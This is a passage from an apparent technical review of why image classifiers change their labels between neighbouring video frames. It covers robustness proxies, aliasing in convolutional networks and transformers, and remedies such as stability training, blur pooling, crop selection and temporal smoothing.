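| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.54 to −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
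| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.54 |
| Pixel-limited attacks (average) | not tested | 0.84 | 0.70 |

(Taori and colleagues ran most tests twice, once on pictures altered in memory and once on altered pictures saved as files, hence the ranges.)

Taori and colleagues think that Gu and colleagues' colour result mostly reflects accuracy, and one of their networks supports this. It was trained on pictures with altered saturation, which almost eliminated the weakness that the proxy measures but barely reduced the weakness on video. Changing the saturation lowered its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 12 for a network without this training. On video, its accuracy still dropped by 18 points, compared with 19 for the other network.

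The two columns of correlations also describe different groups of networks. Gu and colleagues gave all 24 of their networks the same treatment in training, with no colour changes, noise or attacks, so the networks differ in design and pretraining. Taori and colleagues excluded ordinary networks from these correlations and used only those with some defence or extra training data. The adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the pattern. They withstand attacks and are steadier on video than their accuracy predicts, but Taori and colleagues note that they become less robust to contrast changes. One such group can produce a high correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness on video, and a negative one between robustness to contrast changes and robustness on video, even if neither relation holds among the other networks.

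In their introduction, Taori and colleagues call current synthetic measures "at most weakly predictive" of robustness on natural test sets. That conclusion covers seven test sets, five of which do not measure consistency between frames. It is too sweeping for the two video comparisons, where the correlation with attacks reached 0.84 and 0.70.

### What premise 4 can claim

Premise 4 is too strong as worded. It holds best for pixel-limited attacks on ordinary networks. Almost no errors on neighbouring frames fall within the usual limit on pixel changes, and the attacks can rank networks in the wrong order for steadiness on video. Under Taori and colleagues' four attacks, AlexNet averaged 24% accuracy and ResNet-50 averaged 21%, but on ImageNet-Vid-Robust AlexNet's pm-10 accuracy was about 32% and ResNet-50's was 52.5%. The attacks are more informative among networks with special training,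 because networks hardened against them tend to be steadier on video than others of similar accuracy.

Saturation and brightness tests rank ordinary networks almost correctly, but there is little evidence that they provide information beyond what accuracy already gives. Results for JPEG compression and pixelation depend so much on which networks are tested that neither can safely replace video.

Small shifts remain the best candidate. They had the highest correlation in Gu and colleagues' study and resemble what happens between frames, but Taori and colleagues did not test them, so nobody has shown that the 0.97 correlation holds after correcting for accuracy. Their most similar test, a distortion that stretches small regions of the picture, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.75 with the two video sets after the correction. That is encouraging, although the adversarially trained networks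 may explain this result too.

Premise 4 fits the evidence if it is restated as two claims: passing a synthetic test does not establish that a network is steady on video, and no synthetic test is yet known to predict steadiness, beyond what accuracy predicts, for both ordinary and hardened networks. Running the shift test on Taori and colleagues' networks would show whether even this version is too strong. If shifts predict the video results after the correction for accuracy, researchers could do much of this work by cropping photographs and would need reviewed video mainly to confirm the results.

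## Why a small natural change alters a prediction

Small shifts agreed with video better than any other synthetic change that Gu and colleagues tried, and their effect on a network is also the best understood. Azulay and Weiss argue that small shifts alter predictions because convolutional networks discard positions as a picture passes through their layers, and because the photographs used in training are too similar to make up for the loss.

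### How discarding positions makes a shift matter

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides many small detectors across a picture. One might respond to an eye and another to the tip of an ear. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, each detector's map of responses should also move one pixel to the right. ResNet-50 ends with global pooling, which averages each map over all positions, and an average doesn't depend on where the responses are. By this reasoning, the prediction should be the same wherever the fox stands in the frame. Kunihiko Fukushima made this claim in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks.

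The reasoning fails because networks record responses only at some positions to save computation. The spacing between these positions is called the stride. In the table below, the stride is two, so the layer keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. The narrow detector responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, while the broad one also responds at half strength when the eye is one position off.

| Detector | Eye at position | Responses at positions 0 to 7 | Responses kept | Total |
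|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Narrow | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Broad | 4 | 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Broad | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 1 |

With the narrow detector, a one-pixel shift removes the eye from the total. This is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its fine detail. The broad detector's output has less fine detail, so its total stays the same.

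The sampling theorem states how coarse the sampling may be: the sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Azulay and Weiss use it to work out when pooling still gives a steady result. Let *r*(*x*) be a detector's response at position *x*, and let *xᵢ* be the positions that the layer keeps. The responses are "shiftable" if the kept ones are enough to calculate all the others:

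*r*(*x*) = ∑ᵢ *B*(*x* − *xᵢ*) *r*(*xᵢ*),

where *B* is a fixed function that sets how much each kept response counts at a given distance. Adding up both sides over all positions *x* gives

∑ₓ *r*(*x*) = ∑ᵢ *r*(*xᵢ*) ∑ₓ *B*(*x* − *xᵢ*) = *K* ∑ᵢ *r*(*xᵢ*),

because *B* adds up to the same constant *K* around every kept position. A shift of the picture only moves the responses on the left, so their sum doesn't change. The sum of the kept responses on the right can't change either, and pooling gives the same result as before. The proof assumes that nothing enters or leaves the picture. Its condition is also stricter than necessary, since the broad detector in the table doesn't quite meet it and still has a steady total.

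Strides multiply from layer to layer. In Inception-ResNet-V2, the positions that remain at the end are 60 pixels apart, according to Azulay and Weiss. If the responses aren't shiftable, the result is certain to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Only one in 3,600 possible shifts meets that condition.

Engineers who work with sound or radio signals avoid aliasing by blurring the signal before they sample it. In a neural network, blurring is not always enough, because most layers also apply a non-linear step, such as subtracting a threshold and replacing negative results with zero. This example uses numbers from Azulay and Weiss:

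| Step | Original | Shifted by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (total 1) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 1) |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 (total 16) | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 (total 16) |
| Every second value kept | 0, 4, 4, 0 (total 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (total 8) |
| Threshold of 5 subtracted, negatives set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (total 1) |

(Azulay and Weiss print 6 for the last total, which is correct if values above the threshold stay as they are.)

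The blur keeps the totals equal through the sampling, but the threshold then makes them differ. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned thresholds and detectors, so adding blur alone doesn't guarantee steadiness.

Experiments by Azulay and Weiss support this account. They trained classifiers on the output of a network's intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label for fewer than 5% of images, and the share rose with depth. They also used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, to train a small network that kept every position. Shifts never changed its predictions, and it was about as accurate (roughly 80%) as the same kind of network with strides. This is the most direct evidence that discarding positions causes the problem. However, keeping every position takes too much computation for pictures of ordinary size.

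In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) cut 200 objects out of photographs, placed each on a white background and moved it one pixel at a time to every possible position, which gave 6.5 million pictures. They compared each network's output at every position with its output at a reference position and mapped the similarity. The maps for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 showed a regular grid, as one would expect if the output depends on how the object lines up with the positions kept in downsampling. In versions of the networks with added blur, the grid was much fainter or gone. But the similarity still fell as objects moved farther across the picture, so aliasing explains the differences between neighbouring positions better than those between distant ones.

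### Why training on shifted copies is not enough

Researchers routinely train networks on randomly cropped and resized copies of each photograph, so the same object appears in many slightly different positions. This could in principle teach a network to ignore small shifts, but Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns to do so only for images that resemble the training photographs, because nothing in the training rewards consistent predictions on other images.

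The training photographs are also less varied than their number suggests. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were close-ups with the face in the centre. A network can classify these correctly without learning to recognise a terrier that is small and off to one side.

Two tests on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs measured how often a small shift changes the label. The crop test compared two square crops of each photograph, the second one pixel further along the diagonal. In the embedding test, each photograph was shrunk until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed in a black 224-by-224-pixel frame and moved by one pixel. The tests used pretrained networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras.

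| Network | Library | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

The researchers fixed the size of the shift in advance rather than searching for a harmful one as an attacker would, and it still changed about 6% of labels in the crop test for most of the networks and up to about 30% in the embedding test. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ more from each other than the three PyTorch networks do, so the details of training seem to matter at least as much as the design. Those details also affect whether modern networks are less steady than older ones, as Azulay and Weiss claim. In Keras, ResNet-50 is less steady than VGG16, an older design, but in PyTorch the two are about equally steady.

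Gu and colleagues object that a small picture in a black frame is unlike anything in training, which is a fair criticism of the 30% figure. When Azulay and Weiss made the embedded picture almost as large as the frame, a one-pixel change in its position or size changed the predicted label only about 10% of the time. They accept that the networks are more stable on familiar pictures, and they regard this as supporting their argument. A fully stable network would give the same answer for any picture and its shifted copy, whether or not it had been trained on similar pictures.

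A test that used only ordinary crops is a better reply to the objection. For each photograph, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely ResNet-50's internal representation matched those of the ten most similar training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the photographs with the closest matches, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for those with the poorest matches. The pattern was similar in all three networks they tested. Unusual photographs may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a distant dog among several other objects, so this test alone doesn't show that a lack of similar training pictures causes the label changes.

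Azulay and Weiss's experiment on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it changed the training. They trained one network on pictures shrunk and moved around on a black background, and another on enlarged and cropped pictures. Each network's predictions became steadier mainly on the kind of picture it had trained on.

People who film a moving animal can't compose every frame, so the animal may be small, half hidden or at the edge of the picture. If Azulay and Weiss are right, a network's predictions should be least stable on such frames.

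### Larger training sets and transformers

Azulay and Weiss tested networks trained on about a million photographs. Shifman and Weiss asked whether much larger training sets or newer designs had removed the problem. Each of their one-pixel shifts removed a column of pixels from one side of the picture and added a new column on the other. Every crop of their 1,000 photographs showed the whole object.

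DINOv2 kept its label under 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. Yet for about 37% of the photographs, at least one such shift changed the nearest match, the image with the most similar internal representation. The figures differ so much because the first measures how often the label survived across all the random shifts, while the second counts a photograph if even one shift changed its nearest match.

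| DINOv2, one-pixel shifts | Label changed | Nearest match changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift | 2.4% | 15.2% |
| At least one shift | 6.5% | 37.6% |

Counting photographs for which any shift causes a change, instead of counting random shifts, makes the figures about two and a half times as large. Using the nearest match instead of the label makes them about six times as large, because the match changes more easily. The label changes only if a shift moves the picture from one of 1,000 classes to another. The nearest match comes from a pool of 1,300 images of the same class, such as golf balls, and several may be almost equally similar to the test picture, so a tiny change in the representation can change which one is nearest.

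Shifman and Weiss describe such a replacement as a significant change in the representation, but if two matches were nearly tied, a very small change would be enough to swap them. The 37% figure matters for image search, where users would notice a different result, but it does not mean that DINOv2 misclassifies 37% of photographs after a small shift.

Scale alone does not explain why some networks changed their labels less often than others. An ordinary ResNet-50 changed its label on 5.5% of random one-pixel shifts, more than twice as often as DINOv2. But ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, changed its label on 2.1%. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, changed its label on 5.6%, about as often as ResNet-50, although Shifman and Weiss obtained its labels by a different method.

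DINOv2 and many other recent models are vision transformers, which work on patches of the picture. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting a picture into patches 16 pixels wide is mathematically the same as a convolution with a stride of 16. In *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting grid as one of many possible grids. With 16-pixel patches, the grid can start at 256 different places, and an ordinary transformer uses only one of them. If the camera moves by a pixel, every patch has slightly different contents. In Shifman and Weiss's examples, DINOv2's score for the correct class rises and falls regularly as the crop slides across the photograph, and they attribute this pattern to the patches.

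Michaeli and Soudry tested how much steadier predictions become without aliasing. They rebuilt XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, so that it filtered out detail too fine for its sampling. They then shifted pictures by a random number of pixels, wrapping whatever left one side around to the other. The share of pictures whose label changed fell from 16.3% to 0.8% for the smaller XCiT and from 8.6% to 0.5% for the larger one. Accuracy stayed almost the same. They had also removed the codes that tell a transformer where each patch lies, so the improvement isn't due to the filtering alone.

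When a real camera moves, scenery leaves the picture at one edge and new scenery enters at the other. Shifman and Weiss's results let us estimate how much this matters. They used their more realistic shifts to test AFC, a version of ConvNeXt that is unaffected by wrap-around shifts, in which whatever leaves one edge returns at the other. Any label changes must therefore come from the scenery that enters and leaves. The table shows the share of photographs whose label changed under at least one shift up to the given size.

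| Largest shift | ConvNeXt-T | AFC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 10.2% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 pixels | 17.6% | 6.3% | 64% |
| 5 pixels | 21.2% | 8.9% | 58% |
| 9 pixels | 24.8% | 12.3% | 50% |

Aliasing therefore seems to account for about three-quarters of the affected photographs when the shift is one pixel and half when it is nine. The estimate is rough because the two networks were trained separately and AFC was three points less accurate. But it makes sense that the share falls, because a larger shift replaces more of the picture. Objects in video often move several pixels between frames.

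Two papers from 2026 show that the position of the patch grid still affects current transformers. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the grid at four positions and averaged the results. This raised the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points on tasks that assign a class to every pixel. In a test on street scenes, averaging over four ordinary shifts of the picture gave about half the gain of averaging over grid positions. Kubaty and colleagues combined all the possible grids in one model and improved the accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers by up to 1.13 points. Both results suggest that a single grid misses some information, but neither paper measures how often a label changes when the grid moves.

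### What else changes between frames

Labels can also flip when nothing in the scene moves. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a fixed camera at motionless models of cars and people and ran a detector called YOLOv5 on each frame. They measured how much the number of correctly detected objects changed from one frame to the next, as a share of the objects present. With compressed video and fluorescent light, the largest change was 17.4%. Without compression it was 13.0%, and under a lamp that didn't flicker it was 8.7%. (In a scene with 23 objects, these figures would mean a change of four, three and two objects.)

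Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining changes to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure time and gain (the amplification of the signal) to make the video pleasant to watch. Sensor noise, which a high gain amplifies, may also contribute, as in Pedraza and colleagues' recording of a motionless pen.

Paul and colleagues also found in their experiment that removing compression made the detector steadier, although Shankar and colleagues had judged that compression was not a significant cause of errors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The evidence from Paul and colleagues is limited. The largest change depends on a single pair of frames, and their significance test compares the number of objects detected with and without compression, which doesn't show whether that number fluctuated less.

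Most videos also contain movement, and few movements are simple shifts. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to pictures whose parts move by different amounts, provided that everything a detector responds to moves as one piece. An otter that turns its head breaks this condition, because one side of its face disappears and the other comes into view. Even a perfectly alias-free network then receives new information and may change its prediction. *Not all Views are Created Equal* searches for unstable viewpoints across nine encoders of different designs, including ConvNeXt and transformers.

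Blur also depends on movement, since a fast-moving animal blurs during a long exposure. The human review of frame pairs showed that large changes in pose or blur are not the main cause of the accuracy drop. Small changes may help explain why errors are more common farther from the anchor frame, but larger changes may also contribute.

No study appears to have divided the errors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust among these causes. A researcher could take the misclassified neighbouring frames, align each with its anchor to undo the shift, then match the brightness, and check after each step whether the correct label returns. Much of the remaining error would come from changes that neither step can undo, such as turned heads.

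### Why some clips flip and others do not

Let *m* be the top label's lead in score over the runner-up, and *d* the amount by which a change in the picture reduces that lead. The label flips if *d* is greater than *m*. Aliasing, exposure and pose all affect *d*. If an animal is half hidden or looks much like another species, *m* may be close to zero, and almost any change can then flip the label.

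Small leads of the top score over the runner-up would help explain why errors cluster in a minority of clips, as they did for the ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. This explanation is compatible with aliasing, because a classifier always gives the same answer for exactly the same picture. Even when the lead is small, something such as aliasing must change the scores at least slightly for the prediction to change.

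It is less clear how many flips are near-ties. In Zheng and colleagues' fox frames, the score changed by 36 points, which is far from a near-tie. Azulay and Weiss tried to rule out near-ties by also measuring how much the top label's score changed. In the crop test, the average change was about 4 points for the three PyTorch networks. But an average that low could come from many small changes or a few large ones, so it doesn't show how many flips were near-ties. Azulay and Weiss also found that a network's confidence predicts which photographs will flip, though less well than the photographs' similarity to the training set does. This suggests that unusual photographs have larger score changes as well as smaller leads.

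Recent work on vision-language models also points to near-ties. Wani and colleagues found that shifting pictures turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. They take changes in both directions as a sign that answers lie close to a decision boundary, where one answer overtakes another. The model had answered 61.7% of the questions correctly before the shifts, so a wrong answer was about 1.4 times as likely to become right as a right answer was to become wrong. One would expect this if the model's top answer had a smaller lead when it was wrong. With rotated pictures, however, the two rates were almost equal.

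When a model reasons in writing before it answers, small internal differences between nearly identical images may accumulate from word to word until the model reaches a different answer, as Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*. Their method corrects the model's internal state only at steps where the model is uncertain about the next word, and they report that this recovers original answers without changing stable ones. If a few uncertain steps are enough to change the outcome, a small difference between two images has more chances to change a long answer than to change a single choice of label.

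## What makes predictions steadier, and at what cost

A label flips when the scores change by more than the top answer's lead. A remedy can make the scores change less, widen the lead, or combine the network's answers over several frames without changing the network. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but they tested most of the remedies on photographs altered by software. The few results for classifiers on real neighbouring frames are modest.

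### Stability training

The fox frames with scores of 27% and 63% come from a paper that also proposed a cure. Zheng and colleagues add random noise to each training picture *x* to make a copy *x*′, then train the network to minimise

*L* = *L*₀(*x*) + α × *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)).

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets how much the second term counts. For a classifier that gives label *j* the score *P*(*yⱼ*), they use

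*D* = −∑ⱼ *P*(*yⱼ* | *x*) log *P*(*yⱼ* | *x*′).

Suppose there are only two labels, and "fox" scores 63% on the picture and 27% on the copy. Then *D* is 0.94. If the copy also scored 63%, *D* would be 0.66. *D* reaches zero only when the network is certain of the same label both times, so a low *D* requires confidence as well as agreement.

The noisy copy appears only in the second term. The usual alternative, data augmentation, puts altered copies into *L*₀ as well, so the network has to solve the task on damaged pictures. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a network that ranks images by similarity. Its score (the number of comparisons it ordered correctly minus the number it got wrong) fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise. In stability training, the network only has to give the copy the same output as the clean picture. It could do that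 by giving every picture the same output, but *L*₀ penalises this on the clean pictures.

Zheng and colleagues tested stability training on near-duplicate detection by pairing 650,000 images from Google Image Search with compressed, shrunken or cropped copies. The network had to tell these pairs from pairs of different images. With the threshold set so that 98% of the pairs it flagged were true near-duplicates, stability training raised the share of JPEG pairs it found by 3.0%. On ImageNet, it raised top-1 accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9% for heavily compressed pictures and from 75.1% to 75.7% for moderately compressed ones. Accuracy on the originals barely changed (77.8% and 77.9%).

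Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether their method steadies predictions on video, and one result suggests it may do little against movement. On the ranking task, cropping the pictures lowered the original network's score by 14 points and the stabilised network's by 46. The stabilised network still scored higher on cropped pictures, but only because it started from a higher score on uncropped ones. They also fine-tuned only the last layers, so the earlier layers, where aliasing begins, responded to a shift exactly as before.

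Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on 200 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-18. Stability training was much less sensitive to its settings and reduced accuracy less when the test pictures had a different defect from the training copies. After data augmentation with shrunken pictures, even the best network was almost 10% less accurate on JPEG images than one with no such training, whereas stability training did not reduce accuracy. But training on noise or compression did not noticeably improve accuracy on rotated or cropped pictures. For rotations, Laermann and colleagues had to train on rotated copies, and they got better results with a symmetrical version of *D* that treats neither picture as the original.

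All of their tests used edited photographs too. The loss would also work if a real neighbouring frame, which would include movement, replaced the noisy copy, but neither team tried this. *Time2General* (2026) does something similar for models that assign a class to every pixel of a video. Its loss penalises changes in a pixel's scores between nearby frames only where the correct label stays the same, so a model can still change its prediction when a car drives into that part of the picture.

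### Training on video frames

Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the training videos of the two source collections and tested them on the reviewed frames. For ImageNet-Vid they used every training frame, about 1.2 million from 4,000 videos. The table gives the results on ImageNet-Vid-Robust before and after fine-tuning. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the minimum share of correctly classified anchors that had a misclassified similar frame.

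| Network | Accuracy on anchors | pm-10 accuracy | Drop (points) | Correct anchors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% → 57.3% | 32.0% → 43.6% | 17.4 → 13.7 | 35% → 24% |
| VGG-16 | 66.4% → 78.0% | 47.4% → 61.0% | 19.0 → 17.0 | 29% → 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 80.8% | 52.5% → 65.7% | 15.0 → 15.1 | 22% → 19% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% → 84.8% | 57.0% → 70.2% | 15.8 → 14.6 | 22% → 17% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped every network, raising the share of anchors for which the network got all the similar frames right by at least 11 points. But the drop hardly changed for the two ResNets, and only AlexNet became steadier than its higher accuracy would predict. On YTBB-Robust, the ResNet-50's drop did shrink, from 13.2 to 9.4 points, but its accuracy on anchors rose from 57.0% to 91.4% as it learned the YouTube classes, and a 9.4-point drop is normal for such an accurate network.

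This is unsurprising, because ordinary fine-tuning scores each frame separately. A network that gets one frame of a clip wrong incurs the same kind of loss whether it is right or wrong about the frames on either side. Shankar and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-50 directly on the worst case. For a training frame *xₜ* with label *yₜ*, they replaced the ordinary loss *L* with

max *L*(*f*(*x̂*), *yₜ*),

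where the maximum runs over all frames *x̂* within *k* steps that have the same label. Each update then depends on the frame near *xₜ* that the network handles worst, as adversarial training depends on the most harmful perturbation.

The drop fell to 6.4 points, the smallest of any network trained for the paper. But accuracy was only 36.2% on anchors and 29.8% on pm-10, compared with 80.8% and 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper gives the losses as 31.3 and 22.7 points because it compares with the network before any fine-tuning.) The network with the small drop classified every similar frame correctly for about 330 of the 1,109 anchors, while the ordinarily fine-tuned network did so for about 730, which makes it the better choice for anyone who needs correct labels throughout a clip.

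The drop is smaller mostly because the network got few anchors right to begin with. It lost at least 18% of those, almost the same share as the ordinarily fine-tuned ResNet-50.

Worst-frame training did have some effect, however. The ResNet-50 trained on altered contrast, which Shankar and colleagues also tested, is about as inaccurate, at 38.3% on anchors, but its accuracy dropped by 15.0 points, so low accuracy alone does not make a network this steady. In Taori and colleagues' terms, worst-frame training probably improved effective robustness while making relative robustness sharply negative.

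The training data may explain the collapse in accuracy. People had reviewed the test frames but not the training frames, and a frame only needed the right label to count as a neighbour. If a dog turns away or disappears behind a sofa for a few frames, the worst-case loss selects those frames, so the network trains on pictures in which the dog is hard to see. Removing dissimilar frames first, or mixing the worst-case loss with the ordinary one, would test this explanation. Shankar and colleagues still consider the approach promising.

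Gu and colleagues tested standard training techniques as a milder remedy and measured the results on real neighbouring frames. Besides adversarial logit pairing, they tried weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small; label smoothing, which discourages complete certainty about a label; and three other changes to how the network learns its scores. They tried 25 settings for each technique and kept accuracy within 1.2% of the original.

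The largest gains in conditional accuracy were 1.3 points for VGG19, from a penalty on large scores, and 1.2 points for ResNet-152, from weight decay. No technique helped all 12 network designs. A one-point gain is not trivial when the best networks lose only about 3%, but testing six techniques on 12 designs makes 72 comparisons, and the largest gains will look good partly by chance. Showing that weight decay steadies ResNet-152 would require training the network several times with and without it.

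### Blurring before sampling

If networks are unsteady because they sample their responses too coarsely, then blurring the responses before sampling should help. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, worked out where to put the blur. Many networks use max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each small window and keeps only some of the results. Zhang split this into two steps, finding the largest value at every position and then discarding positions, and inserted a blur between them. This example from the paper uses windows of two values, and the pattern repeats beyond the edges:

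| Step | Original | Shifted by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 (total 2) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (total 4) |
| After max-pooling with blur | ½, 1, ½, 1 (total 3) | ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾ (total 3) |

Without the blur, a shift of one position doubles the total. With it, the total stays the same.

Zhang tested the change on ImageNet by comparing a network's labels for two shifted crops of the same photograph. With the blur, a ResNet-50's labels agreed up to 2.1 percentage points more often, whereas doubling the number of layers gained only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. On short clips generated by software from single photographs, for example by tilting them or adding noise, the share of consecutive frames with different labels fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. The blur requires more computation because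 the network has to calculate responses that it then discards. To limit this, Zhang left the first sampling step of ResNet-50 without a blur.

Adding blur to a network takes little extra computation, but it makes predictions only slightly steadier and helps least where they are least steady. Azulay and Weiss found that for photographs unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the blurred networks' top label. They attribute this to the networks' non-linear steps, which can bring aliasing back after a blur.

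Zhang left consistency on video for later work. Taori and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their 204 networks include modified designs and appear to include Zhang's. Only the adversarially trained networks and Noisy Student clearly stood out from the trend on the two video sets. If blurring makes predictions on video steadier than a network's accuracy would suggest, the effect is probably small.

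### Choosing the same crop

Shifman and Weiss leave the network as it is and change which part of the picture it receives. Their method takes an image of *n* by *n* pixels and works as follows:

1. Compute a score for every possible crop of *k* by *k* pixels with a fixed formula.
2. Discard every crop that lies at the edge or scores no higher than its eight immediate neighbours.
3. Pass the highest-scoring crop that remains to the network and use its answer.

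When the camera turns slightly, most crops of the old picture also appear in the new one, at a different position. If the winning crop is among them, the network receives the same pixels and must give the same answer. The formula that picks the crop doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after a division. Another uses a simple filter that responds to large bright or dark regions.

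The guarantee comes from counting crops. There are *n* − *k* + 1 possible positions in each direction. If the picture can shift by up to Δ pixels either way, the original and shifted pictures together contain (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ)² are in all of them. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that some shift changes the answer is at most

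1 − ((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ) / (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ))².

For the sizes used in the experiments, *n* = 224 and *k* = 140, the limit for a one-pixel shift is 1 − (83/87)², or 9%. For shifts of up to nine pixels it is 58%, which guarantees little. DINOv2 did better than these limits because a good network often gives two different crops the same label. The ranges in the table cover the two scoring formulas.

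| | DINOv2 | With crop selection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.4% to 82.7% |
| Label changed by at least one 1-pixel shift | 6.5% | 1.2% to 1.3% |
| Nearest match changed by at least one 1-pixel shift | 37.6% | 4.9% to 5.3% |
| Label changed by at least one shift of up to 9 pixels | 15.8% | 10.1% to 10.6% |

The method needs no training, and DINOv2's loss of about 1.5 points of accuracy is acceptable given how few labels change. But DINOv2 is a favourable case. Each crop contains only 39% of the picture's area, and ConvNeXt-L, which did almost as well as DINOv2 on whole pictures, lost between 4.5 and 5.4 points. These figures do not support Shifman and Weiss's claim that the loss is negligible for any network.

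The tests covered only shifts of photographs by whole pixels, and the guarantee depends on finding identical crops in both pictures. Two real video frames almost never contain identical crops, because sensor noise alone changes the pixel values. With the random formula, even tiny changes could reorder the scores and send the network a crop from another part of the picture, so this version might cause extra flips on video. The filter for bright and dark regions should be more stable, because a little noise barely changes a sum over a large area. Running both versions on ImageNet-Vid-Robust would settle this without any training.

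### Averaging over time

A program that processes video can also use the fact that the fox in one frame is almost certainly still there in the next. If the labels for three consecutive frames are "fox", "sheep" and "fox", a majority vote corrects the middle one. This works well on recorded video because the program can use the frames before and after.

*A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Emotional Expression Recognition* (2026) uses a long window of this kind. For each frame, it replaces each expression's score with the median of that expression's scores over the 101 frames centred on it. In live use, the program would have to wait for the 50 later frames, which takes 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second, long enough for a car at 30 miles per hour to travel more than 70 feet.

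A vote over only past frames doesn't have to wait for future ones, but its prediction still lags when the scene changes. If a dog leaves the picture and a cat takes its place, a vote over the last 101 frames still gives "dog" for the first 50 frames of the cat. Shankar and colleagues mention this delay as a reason image models need to be reliable on single frames, and add that smoothing live video is much less effective than smoothing a recording.

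A shorter window reduces the delay but corrects only shorter errors. On YTBB-Robust, combining the two studies' figures gives an estimate of about six wrong frames around each affected anchor. If the six come in a row, the window must be at least 13 frames long for the correct label to win the vote, which means waiting for six later frames, or 0.2 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for many uses. But if a network is wrong on most frames of a clip, voting makes its output steadier by replacing the few correct answers with wrong ones.

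Another common method keeps a running average,

*s̃ₜ* = β*sₜ* + (1 − β)*s̃ₜ*₋₁,

where *sₜ* is the new score, *s̃ₜ*₋₁ is the previous average and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the fox score alternates between 63% and 27%. With β = ½, the average soon settles into alternating between 51% and 39%. The swing is only a third as large, but with a threshold of 50% the answer still flips on every frame. A smaller β would stop the flips and make the program slower to notice a real change.

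Fixed averaging at each pixel has a further problem when the camera moves, because the same pixel then shows a different part of the scene. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured this effect in drone video. In five scenes, a model that labels every pixel changed its label at 30.25% of positions between consecutive sampled frames. When the researchers corrected for the drone's movement to compare the same points in the scene, the figure was still 26.24%, so camera movement explained only about an eighth of the label changes.

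*Instant Video Models* replaces the fixed β with a small added network that computes a value for each internal feature from the current and previous frames. One version can also include features from neighbouring positions, so that the average follows a moving object. The method uses no future frames and leaves the original model unchanged. On real video, it reduced the frame-to-frame variation in an image-enhancement model's output by up to about 35% while slightly improving picture quality. Averaging with a fixed β also made the output steadier, but it lowered picture quality.

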